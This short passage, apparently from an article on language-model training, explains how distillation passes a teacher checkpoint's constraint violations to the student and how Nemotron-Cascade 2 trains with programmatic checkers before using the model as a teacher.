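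An old checkpoint also limits what distillation can achieve, because the student learns the teacher's mistakes too. If the checkpoint breaks a quarter of its constraints, the student will learn to do the same. Training with checkers can raise compliance further, but only on constraints that a program can test. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* first trains a model with checkers and then uses it as a teacher, so the student also learns behavior that the checkers didn't measure.
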